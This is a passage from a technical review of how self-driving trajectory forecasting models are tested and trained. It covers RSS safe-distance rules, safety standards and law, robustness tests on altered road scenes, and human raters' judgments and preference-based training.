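| Acceleration of pedestrians | 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists keep to permitted lanes and the road | – | 31.07% |

Most of these failures came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a missing cycle lane, so the table does not show how often people misbehaved. Even so, it shows that the assumptions suited drivers better than pedestrians and cyclists. For instance, the pedestrian limit of 2 m/s is less than half the speed one study in the IEEE review recorded for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

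In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the real paths always stayed inside the forecast regions. On the Munich drives, a planner usually found a collision-free path around the regions, but it ran on the recordings afterwards and did not control the car. In one scene where it failed, the software had no information about right of way, so the forecast allowed an oncoming vehicle to cross the test car's lane.

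### RSS inside a forecasting model

SafeCast (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is a learned forecasting model that uses RSS safe distances. It calculates these distances for each vehicle at each moment, both along the road and sideways, and feeds them into a neural network together with the positions of nearby road users. Another part of the network processes speed, acceleration and vehicle type. The model then assigns probabilities to combinations of manoeuvres, such as turning left while slowing down, and forecasts a path for each.

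Liao and colleagues tested the model on four sets of recordings. On three of them, the model used 3 seconds of motion to predict the next 5. The table gives the root-mean-square error at the end of the forecast, a form of displacement error that penalises large mistakes more heavily.

| Recordings | SafeCast | Best earlier model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (American highways) | 2.89 m | 3.40 m |
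| HighD (German highways) | 0.79 m | 1.01 m |
| MoCAD (Macao) | 2.99 m | 3.32 m |

On the fourth set, the urban ApolloScape recordings, SafeCast reduced a weighted average displacement error by 2.5 per cent over 3 seconds.

RSS probably explains only a small part of this lead. When the researchers removed the component that combines RSS distances with the positions of nearby vehicles, the error on NGSIM rose from 2.89 to 3.02 metres, still well below that of the best earlier model. Removing the component that separates possible manoeuvres raised it to 3.70 metres. Even the smaller rise may not come entirely from RSS, because the researchers removed part of the network along with the distances. They compared versions with and without RSS more directly in three example scenes. In one, the version without RSS wrongly forecast an unsafe lane change.

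Liao and colleagues' results do not establish that the forecasts are "inherently safety-compliant", as they describe them. They report displacement errors, but not how many forecasts include collisions or break the RSS distances. The training rewards the model for matching recorded paths and does not penalise it for ignoring the safe distances.

SafeCast also estimates limits such as maximum braking from recorded driving instead of fixing them in advance. This makes the model more realistic but can weaken the safety rule. If the drivers in a recording never braked harder than 5 m/s², using this as $b_{\max}$ would reduce the safe gap in the earlier example from 62.6 to 47.6 metres, even though the same cars could brake much harder in an emergency.

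### Rules for safe driving and forecasts of real driving

A rule about how people should drive can be a poor guide to what they will do next. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s is following another car at a steady 30 metres. RSS, with the values used earlier, would require the driver to brake until the gap had roughly doubled. A model that assumed people follow the rule would predict this braking, but most drivers already following at that distance will probably stay there. A self-driving car that used this model to plan a lane change in front of such a driver would be relying on space that might never appear.

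SafeCast can avoid this mistake because it uses the safe distances only as inputs, so the network can learn from recordings that people often follow too closely. This also means that RSS gives no guarantee about SafeCast's forecasts. Set-based prediction offers a guarantee, but only while other people follow the rules it assumes.

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* proposes combining a learned model, which would predict people's expected actions, with explicit contracts, which would limit what they might do in rare cases. One possible contract is that drivers do not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. The argument for contracts is that a model would need trillions of kilometres of driving data to learn the limits of very rare behaviour accurately. But ordinary driving can look like a breach of contract. For example,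 the highway driver whom Zhan and colleagues observed opened a gap and then closed it.

Formal rules are therefore more useful for deciding what a car must be ready for than for predicting what people will probably do. For example, the RSS limit on the front car's braking requires the car behind to leave enough room in case the front car brakes at 8 m/s², whether or not it is likely to.

### Competent drivers in safety standards and law

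Car makers use two broader safety standards. ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance falls short. ISO 21448 would cover a forecasting model that runs exactly as designed but gives a car no chance of going straight on when its driver has forgotten to turn off the indicator.

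ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing, changing and retesting the system. A forgotten indicator, for example, may begin as an unknown hazard and become a known one after a near miss. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse of the system itself, which is distinct from foreseeable behaviour by other road users.

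This is mainly a process for finding and reducing danger, and someone must still decide what the car should handle. Patel and colleagues point out that developers lack standardised conditions for specifying this, and must keep adjusting the specification to experience on the road and to cultural differences. The IEEE overview seems to go too far in presenting standard 2846 as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk, since it leaves the crucial numbers open.

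Laws on automated driving tend to compare the system with a human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, prohibits an active system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where it gives no specific test, it refers to what a competent and careful human driver could do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the whole Act.

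These laws set a standard for how the car drives and leave the design of its forecasting model to the developer. The car could still fail the legal test if its model omits behaviour that a competent driver would expect. Unlike RSS, the "competent driver" standard does not specify a safe distance in metres.

### Who chooses the numbers

German rules allow a self-driving car to assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to the IEEE overview. The overview also cites the UN regulation, which classes braking by the automated system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The working group treats this threshold as a boundary for foreseeable behaviour, although the clause concerns the system's own braking, not that of the car ahead. According to the overview, these were the only such assumptions in regulation in January 2022.

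The next table shows how the choice of values changes the RSS gap at 20 m/s. Each row changes one value from the original example.

| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 47.6 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 87.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 40.6 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 43.2 m |

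Engineers can measure how quickly their own car responds and how well it brakes. The assumed limit on the front car's braking is harder to settle because it depends on how much danger from others people think a driver should allow for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. They warn that very cautious values would block traffic and confuse other drivers. For example, if the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still.

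No set of values can rule out every crash. A car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the self-driving car does not cause a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. The proof depends on the car measuring distances and speeds correctly.

A regulator who sets a limit is therefore also deciding which crashes to accept. If the front car's assumed maximum braking were set at 5 m/s², cars could follow 15 metres closer than in the original example. But if the front car braked at 8 m/s², a car that obeyed the rule could hit it at up to 11 m/s. Recordings can help show how often drivers brake that hard, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the shorter gap is worth the risk.

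## Tests of forecasting models on recorded and altered traffic scenes

Researchers can turn some of what people agree on about driving into automated checks and run them on thousands of forecasts. A check might count how many forecast paths leave the road, or how often a model's forecasts omit the possibility that an oncoming driver will go first. Some studies run these checks on unaltered recordings of traffic. Others first alter the scene in a way that should either change the forecast in an obvious direction or leave it the same.

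### Driving habits on two highways

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same habits in the forecasts of their three models as in recordings of drivers. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that learns directly from past paths. IPBT also uses neural networks, but builds its forecasts from candidate paths and checks them for collisions. BIP-KM infers each driver's goal from a map and simple physics, and ignores other vehicles. Each model received 3 seconds of motion and forecast the next 5 seconds. The researchers examined only the most probable path from each model.

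One habit concerns merging. The researchers measured how far ahead of a highway vehicle $h$ a merging vehicle $m$ would reach the merging point if both kept their speed:

$$T = \frac{d_h}{v_h} - \frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merging point and $v$ is the speed. If the merging car is 60 metres away at 20 m/s and the highway car is 100 metres away at 25 m/s, the merging car has a lead of 1 second. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead went first. All three models reproduced this pattern with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. BIP-KM did so without taking other vehicles into account, so a model can pass this test without representing how drivers respond to one another.

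Lane changes were harder to reproduce. On US101, the less congested highway, drivers changed lanes more often as they closed in on a slower car, and CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM largely matched this. On the congested I-80, no model matched the drivers' lane changes when predicting more than 1 second ahead. No model reproduced the courtesy lane changes on US101 either, but this says little about the models' accuracy because the evidence that drivers tended to make such changes was weak.

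The researchers also drew a border of 0.3 metres around every vehicle and counted how often the borders overlapped. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases for both drivers and models, but none of the models kept clear of other vehicles as well as the drivers did. The test may exaggerate the difference because the surrounding vehicles stayed on their recorded paths and could not make room for a forecast lane change, as real drivers might.

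### Who goes first

When two cars' paths cross, a planner needs to know which car will go first. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' forecasts include both possible orders. Mode collapse occurs when a model offers several forecasts but omits a distinct future that could happen.

Their test draws a line from one car to the other and follows its direction $\theta_i$ at each time step $i$. The total rotation is

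$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i)$$

As two cars cross paths, the line between them turns clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. To find out whether both orders are still possible, the researchers simulate one car speeding up while the other brakes, and then the reverse. The cars stay on their recorded paths and within comfortable limits of 1.47 m/s² for speeding up or braking and 1.18 m/s² for sideways acceleration. An order is possible if the simulated cars do not collide. Mode collapse occurs when an order is possible but appears in none of the model's forecasts.

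The data came from nuScenes, a public set of urban recordings. Of 16,756 pairs of vehicles that appeared together, only 351 crossed or joined paths closely enough to count, and 41 of those were in the part reserved for testing. AgentFormer, a 2021 model, made five joint forecasts for each scene. The comparison included a rule that every car keeps its present speed and direction, and an "oracle" that was given the cars' real paths but not their speeds. The first three rows of the table give percentages of the time steps before one order became inevitable. The last row gives the usual best-of-five displacement error across all the test scenes.

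| | AgentFormer | Constant speed and direction | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable forecast has the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| At least one forecast has the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| A possible order is missing | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Joint minADE over 6 seconds | 2.86 m | 3.64 m | 3.56 m |

AgentFormer had the lowest displacement error, but its most probable forecast predicted the cars' order less reliably than extending each car's present motion did. In one scene, all five of its forecasts had the right order at nine of the 11 time steps tested. At the other two, the forecasts included both orders, but the model ranked the wrong one as more probable.

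The 70 per cent figure overstates the danger. Many of the missing orders were unlikely, and the simulation checks for collisions but not for right of way, so it can count an order as possible when one driver faces a stop sign. Some omissions are also unavoidable, because five forecasts cannot cover every combination in a busy scene. It is more worrying that in two of the 41 pairs, none of AgentFormer's forecasts had the right order even at the last moment when both orders were still possible, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The researchers also tried a second learned model, but could not reproduce its published performance and do not treat its poor results as representative.

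The hardest decisions to forecast are those that surprise other drivers, such as pulling out into a very small gap or waiting when there is plenty of room. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such cases, using three datasets that cover left turns and a crossing in driving simulators, and real roundabouts filmed by a drone. In one version, the researchers held back for testing the fifth of cases with the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected ones, and trained the models on the rest.

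The study compared Commotions, a model built on theories of how people perceive and decide, with a neural network, Trajectron++, and a simple statistical model, logistic regression. Commotions simulates drivers who see imperfectly, consider what the other driver wants and change course only when enough evidence has built up. On the surprising cases, it predicted whether drivers would take the gap significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons. It was never significantly better than Trajectron++ on these cases, and was significantly worse in two of the eight comparisons. Trajectron++ had fuller information about the vehicles' positions, which may explain its advantage.

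### Maps, bends and crowded scenes

A single average can also hide the kinds of road on which a model does badly. *Beyond ADE and FDE* sorts 9,041 samples from nuScenes by the number of road users and the shape of the road, and compares AgentFormer's 3-second forecasts with and without a map. With the map, its average error was 1.82 metres on straight roads and 2.26 metres on curved ones. Error was lower in scenes with nine or more road users than in scenes with one, perhaps because crowded traffic moves more slowly and so covers less distance.

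Removing the map raised AgentFormer's overall error only from 1.86 to 1.98 metres, or 6 per cent. This suggests that the model gets most of its accuracy from past motion, although the study treats the result as a dangerous dependence on maps. Even on curved roads, where drivers rely on seeing where the road goes, the error rose only about 7 per cent. Because the study scores forecasts by displacement error, it can show where a model is less accurate but not whether drivers would accept its forecasts.

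### Bending the road

A forecast that a car will leave the road for no reason clearly contradicts what drivers know, and a computer can detect it by comparing the forecast path with a map. This check finds very little on ordinary recordings. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) tested three leading models of the time on the Argoverse recordings from Pittsburgh and Miami. At most 2 per cent of scenes produced an off-road forecast, and more than 90 per cent of these cases were caused by errors in the dataset's map of the drivable area rather than by the models. Koschi and Althoff had the same problem with map gaps on their Munich drives.

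To make the test harder, Bahari and colleagues bent the road ahead of each car. They turned the scene so that the car pointed along the $x$ axis, and then moved every point on the map sideways:

$$\tilde{y} = y + f(x - b)$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative values, and $b$ is 5 metres, so the road stays the same until 5 metres ahead of the car. The car's past path therefore gives no hint of the bend. The researchers used single turns, double turns and a rippling road, for which

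$$f(x) = \gamma_1\,(1 - \cos 2\pi\gamma_2 x)$$

In one example, $\gamma_1$ is 6 metres and $\gamma_2$ is 0.017 per metre, so the road curves 12 metres to one side over about 29 metres and then back.

They took several steps to keep these scenes realistic. A car can follow a bend of radius $R$ only up to a speed of

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$, the grip between tyres and road, is 0.7. If the recorded car was going faster than its new road allowed, the researchers slowed down its past motion. They also ran a simple rule-based model that follows the middle of the lane within the limits of a car's steering. It stayed on the road in almost every altered scene, so the bends were drivable. Finally, they searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where one of the models, LaneGCN,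 also forecast that a car would leave the road. They present these places as examples and give no failure rate for them.

The table shows the percentage of scenes in which at least one point of the forecast was off the road.

| Model | Recorded scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows how many scenes somebody could alter to make each model fail. For each scene, the researchers tried up to 60 alterations and kept the one that sent the most of that model's forecast off the road, so the figures are not the failure rates to expect on winding roads. More than one design has this weakness. Scenes chosen because LaneGCN failed on them also produced off-road forecasts from WIMP in 61 per cent of cases.

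The scenes are also less natural than the speed limit makes them seem. The tightest part of the rippling road described above has a radius of about 15 metres, so the formula allows a car to approach it at 10 m/s. At the sideways acceleration limit that Hugenholtz and colleagues use for comfortable driving, a car would take the same bend at about 4 m/s. A driver who could see the bend would normally have slowed down well before it, so a car still doing 10 m/s half a second away would be unusual. A model trained on ordinary traffic may treat the speed as evidence that the road is straight. A person would still expect the driver to brake and steer, or at worst to run wide, rather than carry on as if the bend were absent.

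Bahari and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore the road because, in most training scenes, a car's past motion already indicates where it will go. When they trained LaneGCN further on data that included bent roads, the share of altered scenes with an off-road forecast fell from 66 to 46 per cent. The usual score, average displacement error on the original scenes, stayed at 1.35 metres, so it showed neither the fault nor the improvement.

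### Repairs that build in the road or the rules

In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) found a more effective fix that leaves the model's design unchanged. They describe each position by its distance along the lane's centerline and its distance to one side of that line, called Frenet coordinates. A winding lane becomes a straight line in these coordinates, so a model that continues a vehicle's earlier motion will follow the bend.

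The software, called a wrapper, first finds each sequence of lanes that a vehicle could follow. It converts the whole scene into the coordinates of each sequence, runs the forecasting model on each version and converts the resulting paths back. It then removes near-duplicates and keeps six forecasts.

On the three kinds of bent road, the ordinary versions of LaneGCN and Waymo's MultiPath++ put between 38 and 73 per cent of their probability on forecasts that left the road at any point. With the wrapper, this fell to between 2.9 and 3.7 per cent. LaneGCN trained without the vehicle's past motion still put at least 55 per cent of its probability on off-road paths, and its forecasts for ordinary scenes became much worse.

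The wrapper raised LaneGCN's best-of-six error on the original scenes from 0.65 to 0.74 metres. Forecasts that stayed on the road could still be inaccurate. On the altered scenes, the wrapped models' most probable path ended more than 2 metres from the expected position in 70 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 54 to 60 per cent on the original scenes. The expected position on the altered scenes is an estimate, because nobody drove on those roads.

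Building in traffic rules is riskier, because people break them. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) studied the Motion Transformer, a 2022 model that scores well on Waymo's benchmark. The model starts from the same 64 typical destinations in every scene, and these often fall off the road. The researchers replaced a vehicle's destinations with points it could legally reach in 8 seconds, allowing for speeds up to 15 miles per hour over the limit. They also made a version that combined the legal destinations with the original ones.

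At 8 seconds, the best forecast for a vehicle was on average 2.63 metres from its true position with the original destinations, 2.57 metres with legal ones and 2.55 metres with the mixture. The researchers sorted about 122,000 recorded paths by how far each ended from the nearest legally reachable point. When that distance was under 1 metre, both new versions were about 20 centimetres more accurate than the original. Beyond 1.5 metres, the version with only legal destinations became less accurate than the original, while the mixed version stayed more accurate up to about 3 metres.

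The mixed version predicted an illegal U-turn and a driver cutting across several lanes into oncoming traffic, but the legal-only version missed both. A developer comparing the original and legal-only versions by average error at 8 seconds would still choose the legal-only one, because such manoeuvres are too rare to affect the average much. Demmler and colleagues suggest that a separate component could handle illegal driving, but this would be safe only if the component recognised the manoeuvre in time.

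The examples also show why breaking the rules is a poor reason to reject a forecast automatically. In one, a driver left the mapped road to enter a car park missing from the map. A strict check would have marked a correct forecast of this ordinary manoeuvre as an error.

### Removing road users who should not matter

Most people would agree that a car parked on a distant side street has no effect on a driver going straight ahead, so deleting it from the scene should not change the forecast for that driver. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Causal Agents* to test three models from Google and Waymo on the Waymo recordings.

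The altered scenes are realistic only if the deleted road users made no difference to the driver. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user who might influence the driver of the recording vehicle. They were told to include anyone they were unsure about, and one person's mark was enough to keep a road user in the scene. Of the road users kept, 24 per cent had been marked by only one person, which shows how much people differ even on this simple question. On average, they marked 13 per cent of the road users in a scene. The researchers then deleted the others and forecast the recording vehicle's path again.

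For each scene $i$, they compared the best-of-six error before and after the deletion:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\text{altered}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right|$$

The absolute value matters because deletion improved many forecasts. If one error rises from 0.5 to 0.7 metres and another falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the average error stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.2 metres. Across the models, the average absolute change was between 0.07 and 0.23 metres, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. These percentages include improvements, so they measure how unstable the forecasts were rather than how much worse they became.

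Deleting irrelevant traffic barely changed most forecasts, but it shifted a small number by more than a metre. In one scene, a model's forecast no longer included the right turn that the vehicle made. The model with the lowest error was not necessarily the most stable. Surprisingly, deleting relevant road users also improved many of the forecasts from MultiPath++.

Some of this instability may be reasonable. A queue of cars on a side road may not influence a driver, but it can be evidence that the side road has a red light, which a forecasting model could use. Deleting 87 per cent of the road users also leaves unusually empty scenes, and MultiPath++'s forecasts changed less when the researchers deleted fewer of the irrelevant road users. Neither explanation justifies a model no longer predicting a right turn if the map and the vehicle's own motion still support it.

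*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) disputes how serious the problem is. It measures how well several models estimate the effect of removing each road user, using a diagnostic dataset that includes the true effects. Errors were about ten times smaller for road users whose removal had no effect than for those whose removal had one, so the models were already fairly robust to irrelevant traffic. However, they severely underestimated indirect effects, which pass from one road user to another.

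Drivers know that if the first car in a queue brakes, the cars behind it will soon have to brake too. Roelofs and colleagues wanted their labellers to mark only the car directly in front as relevant. Their test could therefore delete the first car as irrelevant, and a model would then score better for ignoring it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these failure rates come from older models. LaneGCN dates from 2020, and both 2025 studies that used nuScenes tested AgentFormer, from 2021. Demmler and colleagues used a newer design, but they tested changes to its destinations and did not bend roads or delete traffic. None of these results gives a failure rate for the larger models companies now use.

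There are reasons to expect some improvement. Roelofs and colleagues found that more training data and randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training both made forecasts more stable. Companies now train on far more data than these researchers had. Training that targets large errors can also help. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) penalised large errors more heavily when training a small network on pedestrians at one German junction. The network's average error fell by about 10 per cent, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, while the number of forecasts with an average error above 1 metre fell by 35 per cent.

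But the likely cause of the off-road forecasts remains. In ordinary traffic, a car's past motion still predicts most of its future motion, so training on even a very large dataset may do little to teach a model to use the road ahead. Developers can test a current model for this weakness with the code that Bahari and colleagues published and the labels that Roelofs and colleagues released.

### Absurd forecasts that pass

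Each check covers only one part of what drivers know, so a poor model can pass it. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a simple rule in which vehicles follow their lanes at one of a few fixed accelerations. On the bent roads, the rule put at most 1.1 per cent of its probability on off-road paths, a better result than that of any learned model. But on the original scenes, its best forecast was on average 2.41 metres from the recorded path, more than three times the error of LaneGCN with the wrapper.

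The test of who goes first counts an order as included if any of the five forecasts contains it, no matter how low that forecast's probability is. A model could therefore pass while giving the right order a probability of 1 in 10,000, even though a planner would probably ignore such an unlikely forecast.

Other forecasts pass because nobody has written a rule against them. Bahari and colleagues show one in which a car suddenly changes lane on a bent road for no apparent reason. Their test counts it as a success because the path never leaves the road, although they call the manoeuvre abnormal. Motional's forecast that a car slowing for a stop sign was about to parallel-park could pass too, because a parking car can stay on the road, travel in the right direction and avoid every other vehicle. Engineers could add a rule about parking near stop signs, but only after somebody had noticed that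 the forecast made no sense.

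## What people say when they judge forecasts and driving

People can notice absurd forecasts that automated checks miss, so researchers have asked them to judge forecasts, pedestrians' intentions and planned paths. The results depend on what the participants can see and on how researchers word the question and combine conflicting answers.

### Forecasts seen from above

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues showed 39 technical experts top-down drawings of traffic scenes with forecasts from two models, PGP and DenseTNT. For each pair of displays, the experts chose the one that was easier to interpret, rated both on a five-point scale and explained their answers.

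| First display or second display | Chose the first | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Paths grouped into manoeuvres with probabilities, or separate paths | 87% | 4.10 and 3.21 |
| Forecast of 6 seconds, or 2 seconds | 85% | 4.33 and 2.87 |
| Several paths, or one (PGP) | 80% | 4.18 and 3.41 |
| Several paths, or one (DenseTNT) | 67% | 3.59 and 3.28 |
| Three paths, or ten (PGP) | 59% | 3.82 and 3.64 |

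The rating differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. DenseTNT's 12 paths had no probabilities attached, which participants said made them hard to interpret.

The survey measured how easy a forecast is to read, not whether drivers would expect it to come true. For example, the grouped display used the researchers' filter to remove wrong-way paths, and it would look just as clear if the filter had removed a correct forecast.

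A view from above also lacks some of the cues a driver has, such as where a pedestrian is looking, though it shows lanes and gaps precisely. When the researchers added pictures from the car's six cameras, 87 per cent of participants found the behaviour of the vehicle in question easier to understand. The view from above can also show things the driver couldn't see, such as a cyclist behind a lorry, and so make a danger that nobody in the car could have foreseen look obvious.

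### Drivers judging pedestrians

In *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) used video recorded from cars instead. They recruited 74 licensed American drivers aged 19 to 77 and showed them 196 videos, each 15 seconds long, of encounters with pedestrians. The researchers had picked these at random from more than 3,000 encounters in which the car and the pedestrian would at some point have been on course to collide. Between 9 and 24 drivers judged each video. They marked, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car ("cross", "not cross" or "not sure"), and explained each change of answer.

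The researchers measured disagreement at each moment $t$ as

$$D_t = 1 - \max_c \frac{n_{c,t}}{n_t}$$

where $n_{c,t}$ is the number of drivers giving answer $c$ and $n_t$ is the total number of drivers. If 12 out of 20 drivers answer "cross", 5 "not cross" and 3 "not sure", disagreement is 40 per cent.

In over 58 per cent of scenes, disagreement averaged less than 20 per cent. But in more than 30 per cent of cases it rose above 50 per cent at some point, meaning that fewer than half the drivers agreed on any one answer. Drivers also disagreed about when a pedestrian's intention changed, and a car needs an answer at those moments to decide whether to brake.

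Even if all the drivers agreed, that would not show they were right, because nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended. Predictions of behaviour would be easier to check, since researchers could count how often pedestrians stepped out when 80 per cent of drivers expected them to.

Jing and colleagues also used the drivers' disagreement in training, giving less weight to moments on which they disagreed more. This raised the model's agreement with the drivers' answers from 60.3 to 61.7 per cent, and agreement reached 63.1 per cent when the model also learned from the drivers' written reasons. When "cross" and "not cross" counted equally in the average, the two changes together raised agreement only from 62.3 to 62.5 per cent. The weighting has a drawback for safety because the model learns least from the pedestrians the drivers disagreed about most, yet a careful driver might slow down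 for someone whom only a quarter of other drivers expected to cross.

### Researchers judging planned paths

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents FluidTest, which evaluates the paths that planners choose for the self-driving car, not forecasts of what other road users will do. It still provides unusually detailed evidence about why raters agree or disagree. The scenes come from *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings of situations that each occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time in daily driving. In 151 of these scenes, raters compared a planner's path with an expert driver's and said whether the planner's path added a threat, or that they were not sure.

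Three of the five raters were researchers on the project. Their answers overlapped in 79 per cent of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two outside raters were less consistent and had trouble picturing how a car would move along a path drawn on camera images.

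Training probably explains much of this difference. Only one of the three researchers knew the full labelling scheme, and the other two began with answers nearly as inconsistent as the outsiders'. Their answers became more consistent after the team added more examples to the instructions. The outsiders never had this training, which Sun and colleagues call a limitation of their study. The researchers' high agreement therefore shows that people can learn to apply the same standard, but not that the standard is correct. The team also removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future and left "not sure" answers out of the comparison, so agreement would probably be lower in a full sample of difficult scenes.

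Some disagreements came from raters' mistakes more than from their attitudes to risk. In one scene, some raters thought a two-way road was one-way and so saw no harm in drifting left. In others, raters missed a small deviation because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully.

Raters' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. In *WOD-E2E*'s own measure, the Rater Feedback Score, raters score three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a planner's score depends on how close its path comes to those three. Sun and colleagues' raters found added threats in 40 per cent of the highest-scoring paths. One path with a perfect score failed to give way to a cyclist whom the expert driver had let pass.

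FluidTest may not be the more accurate of the two. It uses one driver's path as the reference, and its raters are instructed to flag any plausible future risk, so if that driver was unusually cautious, reasonable alternatives could look dangerous.

### Majority, union or expert

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, looking at a phone. A model forecasts that the pedestrian will stay there, and none of its modes has the pedestrian stepping into the road. Five raters judge whether the forecast omits something a competent driver would be ready for. A driving instructor says yes, three other drivers say no and the fifth rater isn't sure.

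| Rule | How it applies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Three of the five see no omission | Acceptable |
| Union of concerns | At least one sees an omission | Unsafe |
| Expert view | The instructor sees an omission | Unsafe |
| Keep every answer | 20% yes, 60% no, 20% not sure | No single label |

If the instructor had said no and one of the other drivers had said yes, the expert rule would have accepted the forecast and the other results would have stayed the same.

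Researchers use several of these rules. Sun and colleagues used the union for one set of labels, counting a threat if any of the three researchers saw one. Roelofs and colleagues likewise kept a road user in the scene if at least one person thought it might matter. Jing and colleagues publish every driver's answer so others can choose how to combine the answers.

A union catches more real problems than a majority but also raises more false alarms. Suppose each of five raters independently notices a real omission 40 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound forecast 5 per cent of the time. The union would catch 92 per cent of the omissions and reject 23 per cent of the sound forecasts. A majority would catch 32 per cent of the omissions and reject 0.1 per cent of the sound forecasts. The union also becomes stricter as the panel grows. With 24 raters, the largest number for any PSI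 video, it would reject 71 per cent of sound forecasts.

Another option is to give more weight to reliable raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this for language models by alternately estimating the right answers and each rater's reliability. The method assumes that there is a true preference behind the conflicting answers. Applied to traffic, it could rate an unusually observant driver as unreliable because that driver would repeatedly disagree with the other raters.

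The best rule for combining raters' answers depends on what a developer means by consensus. If it means what drivers usually do, the share of raters giving each answer is more useful than a single objection, and recordings are better still. If it means what a competent driver would be ready for, one well-founded concern can be enough, so it is sensible to start with the union of all the raters' answers, as long as a trained reviewer removes mistakes such as the misread one-way road.

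### Turning judgements into a training signal

Engineers can use people's choices to train a model as well as to test it. One way is to build a reward model, a second network that learns to score behaviour as people would. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, generated five versions of each of 500 traffic scenes. Labellers picked the most realistic version or said that none was realistic, in which case the recorded scene counted as the winner. For a preferred scene $S_1$ and a rejected scene $S_2$, the reward model $r$ has the loss

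$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(S_1) - r(S_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scoring the preferred scene 2 points higher gives a loss of 0.13, and scoring it 2 points lower gives a loss of 2.13. The researchers then trained the traffic model to earn higher rewards while keeping its original training objective.

The share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27 to 5 per cent when the simulator was set to avoid collisions. But when the simulator steered vehicles towards specified destinations, their acceleration and braking became less like those in the recordings. The reward model's accuracy also became more erratic with more training examples, which Cao and colleagues saw as a possible sign of overfitting.

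A newer method, direct preference optimisation, needs no reward model. It adjusts the forecasting model itself with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^w}{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^l}{\pi^l_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

$\pi^w$ and $\pi^l$ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected paths, and "ref" marks the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. Training raises the preferred path's probability relative to the rejected path's, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original.

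*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a motion forecasting model, but only to its predictions of the self-driving car's own path. Instead of the human raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, chose the best of 12 paths using camera images and a map. This gave 11 preference pairs per scene. The table compares this method with other ways of training the same model.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Average displacement error over 5 s |
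|---|---|---|
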